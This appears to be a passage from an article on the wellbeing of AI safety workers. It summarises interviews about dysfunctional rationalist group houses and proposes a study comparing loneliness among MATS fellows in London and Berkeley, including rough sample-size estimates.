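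Brennan concluded that groups stay healthier when they have practical goals whose success outsiders can judge. Brennan also advised people to keep work, housing and therapy separate and to have several friends who aren't rationalists. The interviews can't be used to estimate how often group houses go wrong, because Brennan sought out people who had known the groups that did. In Brennan's experience, community life is mostly ordinary mutual support and summer barbecues.

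Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of dysfunctional groups, told Brennan that the same organisation can treat two people very differently, depending largely on whether they feel secure enough to object or leave. High rents make it hard to leave a house in Berkeley, but the city has other group houses and employers, so someone who leaves one group can often stay in the community. In a smaller hub, a researcher who shares a flat with the only other safety people in town could depend on them much more, even if none of them has read LessWrong.

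### How to compare the cities

No published study seems to compare the wellbeing of safety workers in different cities. The organiser who spent the summer at Constellation planned to begin interviewing safety workers and some of their relatives, partners and old friends in autumn 2026. The interviews should help explain how relationships change when someone enters the field, but there will probably be too few to show whether safety workers are lonelier in London than in Berkeley.

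A better comparison would follow people who start similar work in both cities. MATS fellows would suit this because many choose a city for a mentor rather than for its social life. Researchers could give them a standard loneliness questionnaire before they arrive, at the end of the programme and a year later. They should also ask about sleep, burnout, how many close friends work outside AI safety, and whether losing the job would mean losing the home. The final survey matters most because MATS houses and feeds its fellows during the programme. Researchers would need to find people who had quit and gone home, since they may be the unhappiest.

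If a third of workers are lonely in one city and a sixth in the other, the study would have a good chance of detecting the difference with about 100 people in each. Detecting a gap of ten percentage points would take about 300 in each. London may not have enough fellows for that, so the researchers would need to recruit from several years of MATS cohorts or get help from employers with staff in both cities.
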